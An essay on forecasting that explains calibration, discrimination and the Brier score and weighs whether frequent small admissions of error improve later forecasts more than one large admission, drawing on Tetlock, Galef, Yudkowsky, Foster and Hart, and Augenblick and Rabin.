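# Whether Admitting Small Errors Often Improves Later Forecasts

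## What counts as an update, an error and a well-calibrated forecast

A probability forecast assigns a number to an event that someone can later check, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 30% chance that the sitting mayor loses the election in May. Regular forecasters often log these numbers and review them once they know the outcomes. Many writers on forecasting advise them to make frequent, small corrections, believing that this builds skill better than rare, large ones.

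Suppose a forecaster spends a year writing down each small slip beside the forecast it spoiled, such as reacting slowly to a poll, being too sure about a court ruling, or never checking how often similar events happen. Judging whether this will improve her forecasts the next year takes evidence, but it also requires defining "slip" and "better", because people who argue over the advice to admit small errors tend to use both words for several things at once.

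### Calibration and discrimination

A single outcome can't prove a forecaster wrong unless she said 0% or 100%. If she gave a mayor a 30% chance of losing and the mayor lost, her forecast may still have been sound, because events with a 30% chance do happen. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), made the same point about a statement judged 70% likely to be true, which can turn out false without invalidating the judgment. But if a judge gives 70% to 10,000 unrelated statements and only 25 of them prove true, the judge is badly calibrated.

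That judge lacks calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. To check it, a researcher collects many forecasts with known outcomes, groups them by probability (everything from 60% to 69%, say) and works out what share of each group came true. A forecaster is overconfident if their 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and underconfident if they come true 95% of the time.

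Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is distinct from calibration. For example, someone who says 60% before every event that happens and 40% before every event that doesn't has perfect discrimination but rather poor calibration.

The Brier score, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), is the usual way to combine the two in one number. On a question with two possible outcomes, it equals 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Giving 70% to what happened scores 0.18, giving it 50% scores 0.5, and giving it 30% scores 0.98. Some papers drop the 2 at the front, which halves every score.

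Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed, and his formula has this property. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, her average score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)². Her forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when she states the true chance.

A long run of Brier scores splits into three pieces. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe the version that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

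Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

The calculation groups forecasts that have the same stated probability. Calibration error is the average, over all forecasts, of 2(stated probability − share of that group that came true)². Discrimination is the average, over all forecasts, of 2(share of that group that came true − b)², where b is the base rate, the share of all events that came true. Uncertainty is 2b(1 − b).

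The uncertainty term equals the score of a forecaster who states the base rate every time. Brier's paper gives an example of ten actual rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. As the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert stress, this term reflects how hard the events were to forecast, not how good the forecasts were.

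The three parts of the score can differ a lot in size. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. For one group of forecasters, calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty was 0.023 − 0.174 + 0.583 = 0.432. (Uncertainty can exceed 0.5 when some questions have more than two possible answers.) Perfect calibration would have lowered that group's score to 0.409, an improvement of about 5%. Any further improvement had to come from better distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

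### Calibration without skill

A forecaster who always states the base rate is calibrated but tells people almost nothing. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical climate in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. The table shows the scores of three forecasters from the paper, converted to the 0 to 2 scale.

| Forecast on wet days / dry days | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
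|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The forecaster who says 75% and 25% is miscalibrated but far more useful than the one who says 50% every day, who is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score of the three.

Good calibration alone does not show skill, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about the weather. In 1998 Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that she can guarantee good calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple recipe. For each probability she might announce, the forecaster tracks a gap, which is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number that should have followed it. Say the 50% forecasts have three rainy days too many, and the 60% forecasts have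 one too few. She now picks between 50% and 60% at random, choosing 50% a quarter of the time and 60% three quarters of the time, so that the two gaps cancel on average (¼ × 3 = ¾ × 1). If it rains, the record at 60% tends to improve by nearly as much as the record at 50% gets worse. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. Day after day, her overall track record holds steady or improves. Foster and Hart call this method "backcasting".

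Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that the guarantee extends beyond the Brier score to every bounded scoring rule under which forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Calibeating Made Simple* that nobody can tell an expert from an uninformative procedure by calibration alone.

The woman with the log could adjust her numbers each month so that her 60% group comes out nearer to 60%. Her calibration chart would look better every year while she learned nothing about elections or courts. Foster and Hart do not accuse real forecasters of doing this on purpose, but they say good calibration is easy enough to achieve that it should surprise nobody. They suggest checking whether good forecasters' new errors tend to offset their old ones.

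Calibration is still useful. A traveller who lands in a strange city can decide whether to take an umbrella from the forecast alone if it rains there on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Foster and Hart also describe a large online retailer whose old sales model was badly calibrated, so the staff who placed the orders had learned to buy more than it suggested. When the company switched to a more accurate and well-calibrated model, it lost money until those staff adjusted.

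Arithmetic can also correct calibration. If it rained on 40% of the days when she said 70%, she can relabel those forecasts as 40%, which removes their calibration error and leaves discrimination unchanged. In their 2023 paper, Foster and Hart prove that she can do something similar in real time by replacing each new forecast with the past hit rate for that same number, which in the long run lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error. The guarantee is weak when there are few forecasts, though. For someone who uses eleven round numbers from 0% to 100% and has a hundred resolved forecasts, their worst-case bound allows the improvement to fall short by about 0.7 on the 0 to 2 scale, which is more than the whole score of a person who says 50% to everything. With a thousand forecasts, the possible shortfall drops to about 0.12. Zhu and Ebert point out that discrimination can't be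 corrected this way. To improve it, she has to get better at seeing which events are likely.

### News, patterns and reasoning errors

In the mayor example, the log-keeper puts the chance of a defeat at 30% on Monday. On Thursday a new poll shows the challenger a little closer, and the log-keeper raises her forecast to 35%. This is an update, a change in a stated probability while the question is still open. It involves no error, and 30% may have been exactly right given what she knew on Monday.

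Atanasov and colleagues illustrate the standard way to count updates with a forecaster who gives Bashar al-Assad a 25% chance of losing power in Syria by a set date, enters 25% again, moves to 45%, and then drops to 9%. Her update frequency is 3, counting the first forecast but not the repeated one, which they class as a confirmation. Her update magnitude is 28 points, the average of her 20-point and 36-point moves.

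At the end of the year she goes through all her resolved forecasts and finds that the ones she put at 80% came true 65% of the time, a pattern she couldn't have seen in any single forecast. Her 80% forecasts average 0.50 on the Brier score, the same as if she had said 50% each time. Had she said 65%, they would have averaged a better 0.455. She needs a fair number of forecasts before she can trust the pattern, though. A perfectly calibrated person with only twenty forecasts at 80% will see 13 or fewer come true about one time in eleven, by luck. With a hundred forecasts, 65 or fewer would come true less than one time in a thousand. Even once she knows that she is overconfident at 80%, she doesn't know which forecasts were too high or why.

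Finally, she rereads her notes on the mayor and sees that she never looked up how often sitting mayors lose. Suppose one in ten do. Her 30% came from a week of bad headlines. This is a reasoning error, a fault in how she reached the forecast given what she could have known that day, whether the mayor wins or loses. When she writes it down as a fault, or tells someone, she makes an admission.

How much hindsight to allow here is a judgment call. Foster and Hart (2021) draw a sensible line. They don't fault a statistician for missing a clever combination of variables that would have predicted much better, but they consider it an embarrassing mistake to issue forecasts that could be improved just by multiplying them by three, because a glance at the record would have been enough to catch it. Forgetting the base rate is closer to the embarrassing kind of mistake, at least where the figure can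 be found with a short search.

Outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning errors. Suppose she looks up the base rate, weighs it against the headlines and the poll, and cuts her forecast from 35% to 15%. If the mayor loses, the better-reasoned 15% scores 1.445, which is worse than the 0.98 her original careless 30% would have scored. Over hundreds of questions such bad luck averages out, but a person who revises her methods after each result will often be reacting to noise.

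Researchers can't tell from a tournament's data whether the cut from 35% to 15% corrected a mistake or responded to a new poll, because either would appear as a 20-point update. Records of how often people change their forecasts therefore don't measure how often they admit mistakes, and anyone who uses them as evidence about admitting mistakes has to establish the link some other way.

### Which later forecasts?

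"Better later forecasts" could mean that a forecaster's last forecast on a mayoral race is more accurate than her first. It usually is, because on the eve of the vote she has polls that nobody had in March, and there is less time left for surprises. Anyone who reads the news and updates their forecast gets this improvement without becoming a better forecaster.

Improvement could also mean that a forecaster does better next year on elections and court cases she has not yet thought about. Only this kind of improvement would show that her skill has grown, and it is the kind that advocates of small corrections promise.

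Improving a forecast on one question is easy to confuse with getting better from one question to the next, even in careful work. Atanasov and colleagues write in their abstract that frequent updaters "improved over time", meaning over the life of a single question. Those forecasters' last forecasts were more accurate than other people's, but their first forecasts were no better. The study also measures updating habits on one half of each forecaster's questions and accuracy on the other half. Because the researchers split the questions at random and not by date, this test can show that a habit goes along with accuracy, but not that it made anyone more accurate over the years.

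Even a proper comparison of this year with next year can mislead, because the Brier score includes an uncertainty term that depends on how often the forecast events happen. If 30% of the events she forecasts happen this year and 10% happen next year, a forecaster who only states the base rate each year will see her Brier score fall from 0.42 to 0.18. In a log that mixes elections, epidemics and share prices, even the base rate means little, because, as Merkle and Hartman note, "yes" is then an arbitrary label. They add that shuffling the labels on two-outcome questions moves the base rate towards 50%. Shuffling does not make one year's questions as hard as another's.

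Tournament researchers, including Atanasov and colleagues, account for this by scoring each person against others who answered the same question. Someone working alone from a private log has no such comparison and can easily mistake a year of easy questions for a year of good forecasting.

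## The case for many small admissions and the case for one large one

The log-keeper could have picked up her habit from several popular works. In *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, the appendix to *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner (2015) compare revising a forecast to flossing, which is boring and sometimes uncomfortable but helps in the long run. Tetlock, one of the researchers behind the Good Judgment Project, calls the top 2% of its participants "superforecasters". He and Gardner write that the best forecasters often move a probability from 0.4 to 0.35, or from 0.6 to 0.65.

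Julia Galef, who co-founded a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning, recommends something similar in her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021), which has a chapter called "How to Be Wrong". On the podcast Two Pages with MBS, she read aloud *Update Yourself Incrementally*, a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the forum LessWrong, and said listeners would see how it had set her on course to write the book.

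### Four premises

Put together, these writers' argument has four premises.

Small corrections hurt less, so people make more of them. In *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Galef said that her workshops had changed her mind about why people reason badly. She had assumed that they needed to learn about biases, but came to think that what held them back was a lack of desire to find the truth. If so, how much it hurts to change one's mind matters a great deal. In *The Scout Mindset* she suggests that people stop confessing to being wrong and talk instead about "updating", which she calls "routine" and "low-key". The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, writes that someone who was 90% sure that global warming is fake and is now 70% sure has no more cause for embarrassment than someone who went from 60% to 40%.

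Frequent corrections also give people more to learn from. Someone who finds a fault every week has about fifty lessons after a year, while someone who waits for a disaster may have one. People who wait years to examine a forecast may also misremember what it was. Alexander's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* includes Tetlock's account of asking experts in 1988 how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. When he asked them in 1992 and 1993 to recall their answers, the numbers they gave were on average 31 percentage points too high.

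The third premise is that small corrections stop a belief from hardening. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. One flip in twenty will look like evidence against that description, even though it is true. Somebody who thinks a true theory can never fail a test has to explain away every tails, and gets better at explaining away evidence with practice. The alternative is to hold the belief with a degree of confidence, lower that confidence a little after a tails, and wait for more flips. Galef said on the MBS podcast that she found this freeing, because each adjustment is "emotionally gentle" and no single piece of evidence puts the whole belief at risk.

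Finally, the habit of admitting small errors is supposed to carry over to large ones. LessWrong's *Updates Thread* invites people to post even trivial changes of belief, on the grounds that discussing them is good practice. In his Bet On It review of *Superforecasting*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes the book's claim that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does.

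### The case for saying "oops"

In 2007 Yudkowsky also wrote the best-known case against small admissions, *The Importance of Saying “Oops”*. He had just read a history of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, and was struck that its executives never admitted to a large mistake. When a failure grew too big to ignore, in his paraphrase, they said it was a pity such a good idea hadn't worked out, and asked how to hide the loss on the balance sheet. After the bankruptcy, the former chief executive Jeff Skilling told Congress that Enron had been a great company.

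Yudkowsky argues that people who admit only small, local errors will make only small, local changes, because the motivation for a big change comes from seeing a big mistake. He adds that people often concede a little to avoid conceding a lot. They say that they were right in principle, or that the plan could have worked, and so protect what they should give up. Looking back on a large mistake in his own thinking, he saw that he had been "grudgingly conceding each millimeter of ground" and learning as little as possible each time. He also thinks one big loss is easier to bear than many small ones.

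Enron is a poor illustration of the case for one large admission. Executives who said that a good idea unfortunately didn't work out were blaming luck and admitting no reasoning error of any size. Their behaviour shows what happens when people admit nothing, so an advocate of small admissions could use the same story.

Yudkowsky's own retreat fits his argument much better, since he did make a series of concessions. But he judged them after he knew his belief was false, and in hindsight every earlier concession looks too small, including those that were the right size for the evidence at the time. He doesn't say how much evidence he had at each stage. There is also a selection problem, because people who conceded a little and turned out to be mostly right have no dramatic story to tell.

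### Do the two posts conflict?

Two of Yudkowsky's essays seem to conflict. In *Update Yourself Incrementally* he says that a belief can survive one or two pieces of contrary evidence, but in *The Importance of Saying "Oops"* he wants "a minimum of contrary evidence" to be enough to destroy a cherished belief.

Most of the conflict goes away because the two posts address different people. The incremental post is for people who refuse to change their minds at all because they think that moving a little means defeat, while the other is for people who move a little to avoid moving a lot. In both, he wants them to go as far as the evidence warrants, as soon as they have it. Even the incremental post ends with a large change of mind, as evidence against a belief accumulates, confidence in it gradually falls, and the person eventually realises that they have already given it up.

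The posts also deal with different acts. The incremental post is about updates, whereas "I've been stupid", one of the phrases Yudkowsky wishes the Enron executives had used, is an admission. Someone could update many times without admitting an error.

The incremental post's advice to "just shift downward a little, and wait for more evidence" is sound, but it also fairly describes what Yudkowsky was doing while he protected his large mistake, and it may have felt just as reasonable then. The remaining practical disagreement is about which habit is safer for people who can't easily tell whether they are being patient or evasive.

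### Ten steps of five points

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by the end of the year. Then one of the governments falls, and a careful reader of the news would put the chance at 30%. She finds that hard to accept. She lowers her forecast to 75% that day, then by five points a week until it reaches 30% in the tenth week. Nothing else relevant happens in the meantime.

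If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who moves to 30% on the first day expects a Brier score of 0.42 on the 0 to 2 scale, the best possible. Stating 75% in the first week adds a penalty of 2 × 0.45² = 0.405. The penalty shrinks with each step and averages about 0.14 over the ten weeks, so her expected score is about 0.56. Even someone who said 50% every week would do better, with an expected score of 0.50.

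If the news instead arrives in ten instalments over the ten weeks, each worth five points, her ten steps match it exactly. The person who jumps to 30% at the first bad headline now has an average penalty of 0.14, the same as hers was before.

In both versions her log contains the same eleven numbers, with an update frequency of 11 and an update magnitude of 5 points. A reader who saw only the log couldn't tell whether she was updating well or conceding too slowly. The damage comes from stating a number she already has reason to think is wrong, not from taking many steps. If she had taken all ten steps on the afternoon the government fell, she would have lost almost nothing.

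She can check by asking what she has learned since her last change. If she has learned nothing, she should have taken the new step earlier. A second check comes from Yudkowsky, who points out that, on average, a person should expect to revise a probability up as much as down. If she expects next week's number, averaged over everything that might happen, to be lower than today's, then today's is too high. A forecast that something will happen by a deadline can properly fall week after week while nothing happens, so a run of drops doesn't prove evasion. The small chance of a big jump upwards on sudden news balances the likely small drops.

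His own coin example shows that a large step can be the right response to one small observation. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a coin is the kind that lands heads 95% of the time, and otherwise thinks it is fair. It lands tails. A fair coin lands tails ten times as often as the biased one, so the odds in favour of the biased coin go from 4 to 1 to 4 to 10, and the probability that it is biased drops to 29%. Shifting "a little" would be a mistake. How far to move depends on how much better the rival explanation predicts what happened, and someone with no rival explanation in mind will tend to move too little.

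Tetlock and Gardner know this, and add that superforecasters "know how to jump" when they see a telling signal. In a passage that Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), they praise updating "in proportion to the weight of the evidence", which only recommends small steps when most news is minor. One LessWrong reader complained that the appendix mostly tells people to find the right balance between two extremes without giving them enough to work out where it lies. The complaint seems fair, because the advice to make small updates except when large ones are needed is true but doesn't help the woman with the treaty forecast.

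### Do cheap admissions teach anything?

The first two premises of the case for small corrections conflict. Galef makes corrections easier by removing the confession. She writes in *The Scout Mindset* that an update improves something "without implying that its previous form was a failure". That attitude is right when the news has changed. But when the forecaster made a reasoning error, the earlier forecast was a failure, and the failure is the part worth learning from. If the log-keeper had written "mayor: updated to 15%" when she finally looked up the base rate, she would have a better forecast but no record that she had skipped the most basic step.

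Galef said on the MBS podcast that being wrong often doesn't mean having done anything wrong, but that sometimes it does, as when she shared a sensational article without double-checking it. But a person choosing between these two descriptions of their own error has an incentive to pick the more flattering one.

The organisers of the Good Judgment Project's tournament asked whether Swiss or French scientists would find elevated levels of polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who had been exhumed eight years after his death. Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* recounts from the book that the superforecaster Bill Flack saw that the Swiss team had delayed its results to do more tests. He knew that polonium can also come from naturally decaying lead and that ruling this out takes time, so the delay suggested that the team had found some. He cautiously raised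 his forecast to 65%, and the Swiss team did find polonium. Flack's update was a good one, but he had no error to admit.

Devyn Duffy's team did badly on the same question. Afterwards he wrote to his teammates that they had all agreed polonium decays too fast to be detectable, and had not done enough to question this, for example by asking an expert. This small admission named a specific fault, and he could apply it to questions unrelated to polonium. Another forecaster, Jean-Pierre Beugoms, found his old comments too brief for him to work out why he had made some forecasts, so he started writing longer comments. The second premise is plausible for notes like these, but much less so for a long list of changed percentages.

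An admission also may not have to be small to be easy. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Galef describes doing something inconsiderate to a friend and spending a week telling herself that the friend probably hadn't noticed. Then she imagined how she would word an apology, saw that it would be bearable, and quickly concluded that she owed one. Imagining the apology made the admission easier without making it smaller. If that works in general, people could make the kind of large admission Yudkowsky describes about as easily as Galef's small ones.

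Another worry is that people may well make more admissions when admitting error is easy, but still make them mostly about things that don't matter. Tetlock and Gardner, for example, had each published a famous line about changing one's mind when the facts change, and had credited it to the economist John Maynard Keynes. While researching *Superforecasting*, Tetlock found no evidence that Keynes had ever said it, and admitted in print that he had been wrong. The correction was honest, but it was easy to make because nothing in the book depended on the quotation.

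### How large is a mistake?

One reader of *The Importance of Saying “Oops”* objected to Yudkowsky's assumption that a big mistake calls for a big change, because a slip in arithmetic can leave an aeroplane without enough fuel. The remedy for that slip is to check the sum. Tetlock and Gardner give a similar warning about post-mortems. People usually learn too little from failure, they write, but it's possible to learn too much, because somebody who was basically on the right track may have made a minor technical mistake with big consequences. A forecaster who discards her whole method after a slip like that will probably get worse.

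A serious error can also look trivial, and this matters more for the log-keeper. Say she habitually skips base rates, and so puts mayors' chances of defeat at 30% when careful work would have given 15%. If 15% is right, this worsens her score by an average of 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 per question. A single result moves her score far more than that, so no individual outcome will reveal the habit. Each time it will look like a small slip, even though it affects every forecast she makes and fixing it means changing how she starts each one.

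The best argument for writing small faults down is that forty notes of "didn't check how often this happens" reveal a habit that no single disaster would. But the notes only help a forecaster if she rereads them and is willing to conclude that her method is bad, which is the large admission Yudkowsky wants. If she treats each note as a separate matter, already dealt with, she is making small admissions without the large one, as he describes.

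The same distinction helps with the premise about hardening. Suppose she believes bad headlines bring down mayors, and three mayors in a row survive terrible press. She could become less sure of the theory each time. Or she could note that the first mayor had a weak opponent, the second had a strong economy, and the third race had low turnout. All three notes might be true, and each is a small, honest correction. But if her confidence in the theory hasn't moved after three failures, she has used the notes to explain them away. She can test a concession by asking whether it lowered her confidence in the belief at stake.

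### Does the habit carry over?

The last premise has the least support in these works. The superforecasting result measures commitment to updating and self-improvement together, so it can't separate the effect of small corrections from that of a general desire to improve, which may lead people to do more of everything that helps.

Galef's stories of large reversals don't show this either. As Alexander retells them, Jerry Taylor, a professional climate change sceptic, began to doubt his position during a television debate, did more research and became an environmental activist. Joshua Harris, a pastor who had written a bestseller against dating, retracted it about twenty years later after many readers told him it had hurt them. Neither story shows that a habit of small admissions came first. Galef also picked them because the people changed their minds, so they can't show how often people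 make small corrections without a large one following.

But someone who admits a small fault every day may come to think of herself as open-minded and stop looking for big ones. Yudkowsky warns his readers against becoming proud of admitting errors, and the warning applies at least as well to people who do it daily.

### Claims that evidence could test

On Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock’s 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, the company that Tetlock co-founded describes the commandments as behaviours "experimentally demonstrated" to improve accuracy. But an experiment on the whole list can't show whether small corrections did any of the work. The dispute depends on narrower claims:

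1. On the same questions, people who update often and in small steps forecast more accurately than people who update rarely and in large ones, even when both groups follow the news equally closely.
2. Small updates keep pace with the evidence. If people are retreating in instalments, their updates will tend to continue in the same direction, and their scores would have been better had they moved further each time.
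3. People are more willing to admit a reasoning error when the admission is small, and this holds for errors that affect many of their forecasts as well as for trivial ones.
4. People who regularly write down their reasoning errors do better on new questions later than people who make as many forecasts and see the same scores but write down no errors.
5. Practice at admitting small errors makes people more likely to admit a large one. Yudkowsky's account suggests that it makes them no more likely, and perhaps less.
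6. People who recognise a large mistake all at once change their methods more, and for longer, than people who concede the same mistake piece by piece. They also don't throw out sound methods along with the bad ones.

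## What probability theory says about the size and number of updates

It is usually hard to judge whether a forecaster's small updates keep pace with the evidence, because nobody knows how far the evidence should have moved her. One careful reader may think a bad poll should lower a candidate's chances by three points, and another may think eight. But the rules of probability limit the pattern that a rational person's updates can form over many questions, whatever each piece of news was worth, and a forecaster who logs her updates can check her own records against those limits.

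### The average of later forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a court will strike down a new law, and the judges will question the lawyers on Thursday. She imagines a hundred cases like this one. The court strikes down the law in 30 of them, and the judges ask hostile questions in 20 of those 30. They also ask hostile questions in 10 of the 70 cases in which the court upholds the law.

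If she hears hostile questions on Thursday, she is in one of 30 cases, and the law falls in 20 of them, so she should raise her forecast to 67%. If she doesn't, she is in one of the other 70, and the law falls in 10 of them, so she should lower it to 14%. She has a 30% chance of moving to 67% and a 70% chance of moving to 14%, and the weighted average is 30%, the same as her current forecast.

Whatever the numbers, the average of her possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals her probability today. Call the event H and the evidence E. If E turns up, her new probability is P(H and E) / P(E). Multiplying that by P(E), the chance that E turns up, gives P(H and E). In the same way, the case where E doesn't turn up contributes P(H and not E). H can happen only in those two ways, so the two probabilities add up to P(H), her probability today. The argument also works for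 evidence with more than two outcomes, and it can be repeated for each new hearing, poll or leak. Statisticians call a series whose expected next value always equals its current value a martingale.

### A budget for changing one's mind

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this property into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They define the movement of a forecast as the sum of its squared changes, so a move from 30% to 40% adds 0.1² = 0.01. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

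The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecast goes from p to q, then

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Since q equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero. In the court example, expected movement is 0.3 × 0.367² + 0.7 × 0.157², or about 0.058. Uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.21 to 0.152.

No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so a question's total expected movement, including the last jump to 0% or 100%, is p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. Augenblick and Rabin check this with the forecast that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it is heads, the forecast goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally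 likely, so the expected movement is their average, 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

A question that starts at 50% therefore has a budget of 0.25. If every step is the same size, that pays for the following number of steps on average:

| First forecast | Budget | Ten-point steps | Five-point steps | One-point steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 16 | 64 | 1,600 |
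| 10% | 0.09 | 9 | 36 | 900 |

The budget is an average, so a rational forecaster will exceed it on some questions, but rarely by much. On a question that starts at 50%, her total movement has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, whatever news arrives. Augenblick and Rabin think the true limit is nearer 1.31. A forecaster who swung between 30% and 70% thirteen times on such a question would have exceeded even 2.07, and would almost certainly have been overreacting to the news or entering very noisy numbers.

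For a rational forecaster, the starting probability determines the expected sum of the squared changes, but not the expected total movement. A forecaster who goes from 50% to certainty in one-point steps, up or down, moves 2,500 points on average, while one who waits for the result moves 50. Both may be rational, so total movement can't distinguish good updating from bad.

### Are small steps better?

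This mathematics does not favour small steps in themselves. A forecaster who says 50%, hears nothing for a year and then reads the result makes the whole expected squared change of 0.25 in one update.

Some members of online forecasting forums picture a sound belief as a random walk that moves up or down one point at a time, and infer that good forecasters should change their numbers constantly. Starting from 50%, such a walk takes an average of 2,500 steps to reach 0% or 100%, which is about seven a day on a year-long question. Other members reply that the averaging property doesn't imply any such walk, and that the one-point step is arbitrary. They are right about the mathematics. At most, the theory implies that if small pieces of news account for much of what there is to learn about a question, there must be a great many of them. Whether they do depends on the question, and an election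 with weekly polls fits the random walk better than a verdict that a jury reaches in private.

Leaving a forecast d away from where the evidence puts it worsens the expected Brier score by 2d² on the 0 to 2 scale. That is 0.0002 for a missed one-point update, 0.005 for five points and 0.08 for twenty. Missing one twenty-point update worsens the score as much as missing sixteen five-point updates or four hundred one-point updates.

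This gives some support to people who care most about large changes of mind, but missed small updates also add up. If the sixteen five-point updates come one after another on the same question, some go up and some go down, and a forecaster who misses them all ends up as far off, on average, as one who misses a single twenty-point update. If a five-point update arrives every day and the forecaster checks the question only every sixteenth day, the average penalty is about 0.04. That is modest, and may be acceptable for someone with a hundred open questions.

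### Forecasts that fall every week

A sound forecast can still be much likelier to fall than to rise, as happens when a deadline approaches and nothing occurs.

Say there is a 10% chance that a minister will resign within ten weeks, with each week equally likely. Out of a hundred such ministers, one resigns in each of the ten weeks and ninety stay. After a quiet first week, 99 ministers are left, nine of whom will still resign in time, so the forecast should drop from 10% to 9.1%. It keeps dropping by about a point for every quiet week, until it reaches zero. If the minister resigns in the first week, the forecast jumps to 100%. The average forecast at the end of that week is 0.99 × 9.1% + 0.01 × 100%, which is 10%, as it should be.

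Nine times in ten, the forecast will drop ten times in a row, for a total movement of about 0.001, roughly a ninetieth of the budget of 0.09. The rare jumps account for the rest, at between 0.8 and 1 each. A forecaster who anticipated the drops by starting at 0% would expect a worse Brier score (0.20) than one who started at 10% (0.18).

Deadlines aren't the only reason a forecast may be more likely to rise than fall. A forecaster who makes a president a 60% favourite for re-election presumably thinks the evidence favours the president, and may expect the next piece of evidence to do so too. She could move up to 63% two times out of three and down to 54% the third time, and her average forecast would still be 60%. Over a whole campaign, many good forecasts on favourites will rise gradually and a few will fall sharply.

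This makes it difficult to show from a single question that someone conceded too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin use the example of a politician who wins unless he makes a gaffe before polling day. If his chances start at 50% with many days to go, each quiet day raises them slightly. If he wins, they will have risen to near certainty with almost no movement, measured as the sum of squared changes. The ten-week retreat from 80% to 30% on the treaty question also produces only 0.025 of movement, where a single jump would have produced 0.25. Slow concession shows up only as too little movement on average over many questions.

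### How people depart from the standard

Psychologists began comparing people with this standard in the 1960s, and Ward Edwards ran much of the early work at the University of Michigan. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes a first experiment with four hypotheses, twelve possible observations and a display of all 48 probabilities linking them. The students' estimates were nearly always too cautious, meaning too high when the right answer was low and too low when it was high. Edwards suspected that the task was causing this, so he and his colleagues kept simplifying it. Students were still too cautious in the simplest version, where they judged which of two bags of red and blue poker chips a sample came from.

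Suppose one bag is 70% red and the other 30% red, and twelve draws from one of them give eight red chips and four blue. The odds in favour of the mostly red bag are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Edwards's *Conservatism in human information processing*, reprinted in a 1982 collection, gives a rule of thumb that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should. By that rule, a typical person would put the probability between 66% and 84%.

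He thought the main cause was that people understand what each chip means but combine the chips badly. He proposed having people judge how strongly each item of evidence pointed one way and letting a machine do the multiplication. A forecaster can do the same with a calculator, though for a court hearing she has to guess the ratios, which in the experiment the experimenter printed on the display.

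Edwards did find one exception, which was that people revised their beliefs too much when each observation was nearly worthless. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, also found that people became less cautious as each observation became less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found the same pattern in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets, where people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence.

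Forecasters also have to notice when the world has changed. Massey and Wu (2005) studied this in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. A computer drew coloured balls from a mostly red urn and could switch permanently to a mostly blue one at any draw. Participants knew the mix in each urn, which ranged from 60/40 to 90/10, and the chance of a switch at each draw, which ranged from about 2% to 20%. In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of each next ball. When switches were rare and the urns were similar, they first bet on blue when there was on average only an 11% chance that the switch had happened. When switches were common and the urns were very different, they waited until the chance was 90%.

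Massey and Wu call this system neglect. People respond to the balls they see and give too little weight to the process that produced them, so they react in much the same way even when the settings call for very different reactions. They overreact when the process is stable and the signals are noisy, and underreact when the process is unstable and the signals are clear. A second experiment used sequences chosen so that the right answer was about the same in every setting. It produced the same pattern, which makes the pattern hard to explain as random error.

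The pattern is relative, however, and how much people update overall depends on how they answer. Students who stated a probability after every ball moved too little in eleven of the twelve settings. Those who had to name a colour changed their prediction on 16% of the draws, when they should have changed it on 11%. Massey and Wu suggest that people using a sliding scale tend to make small adjustments from their last answer, which they can't do when choosing between two colours. If so, stating probabilities may itself encourage people to update in small steps.

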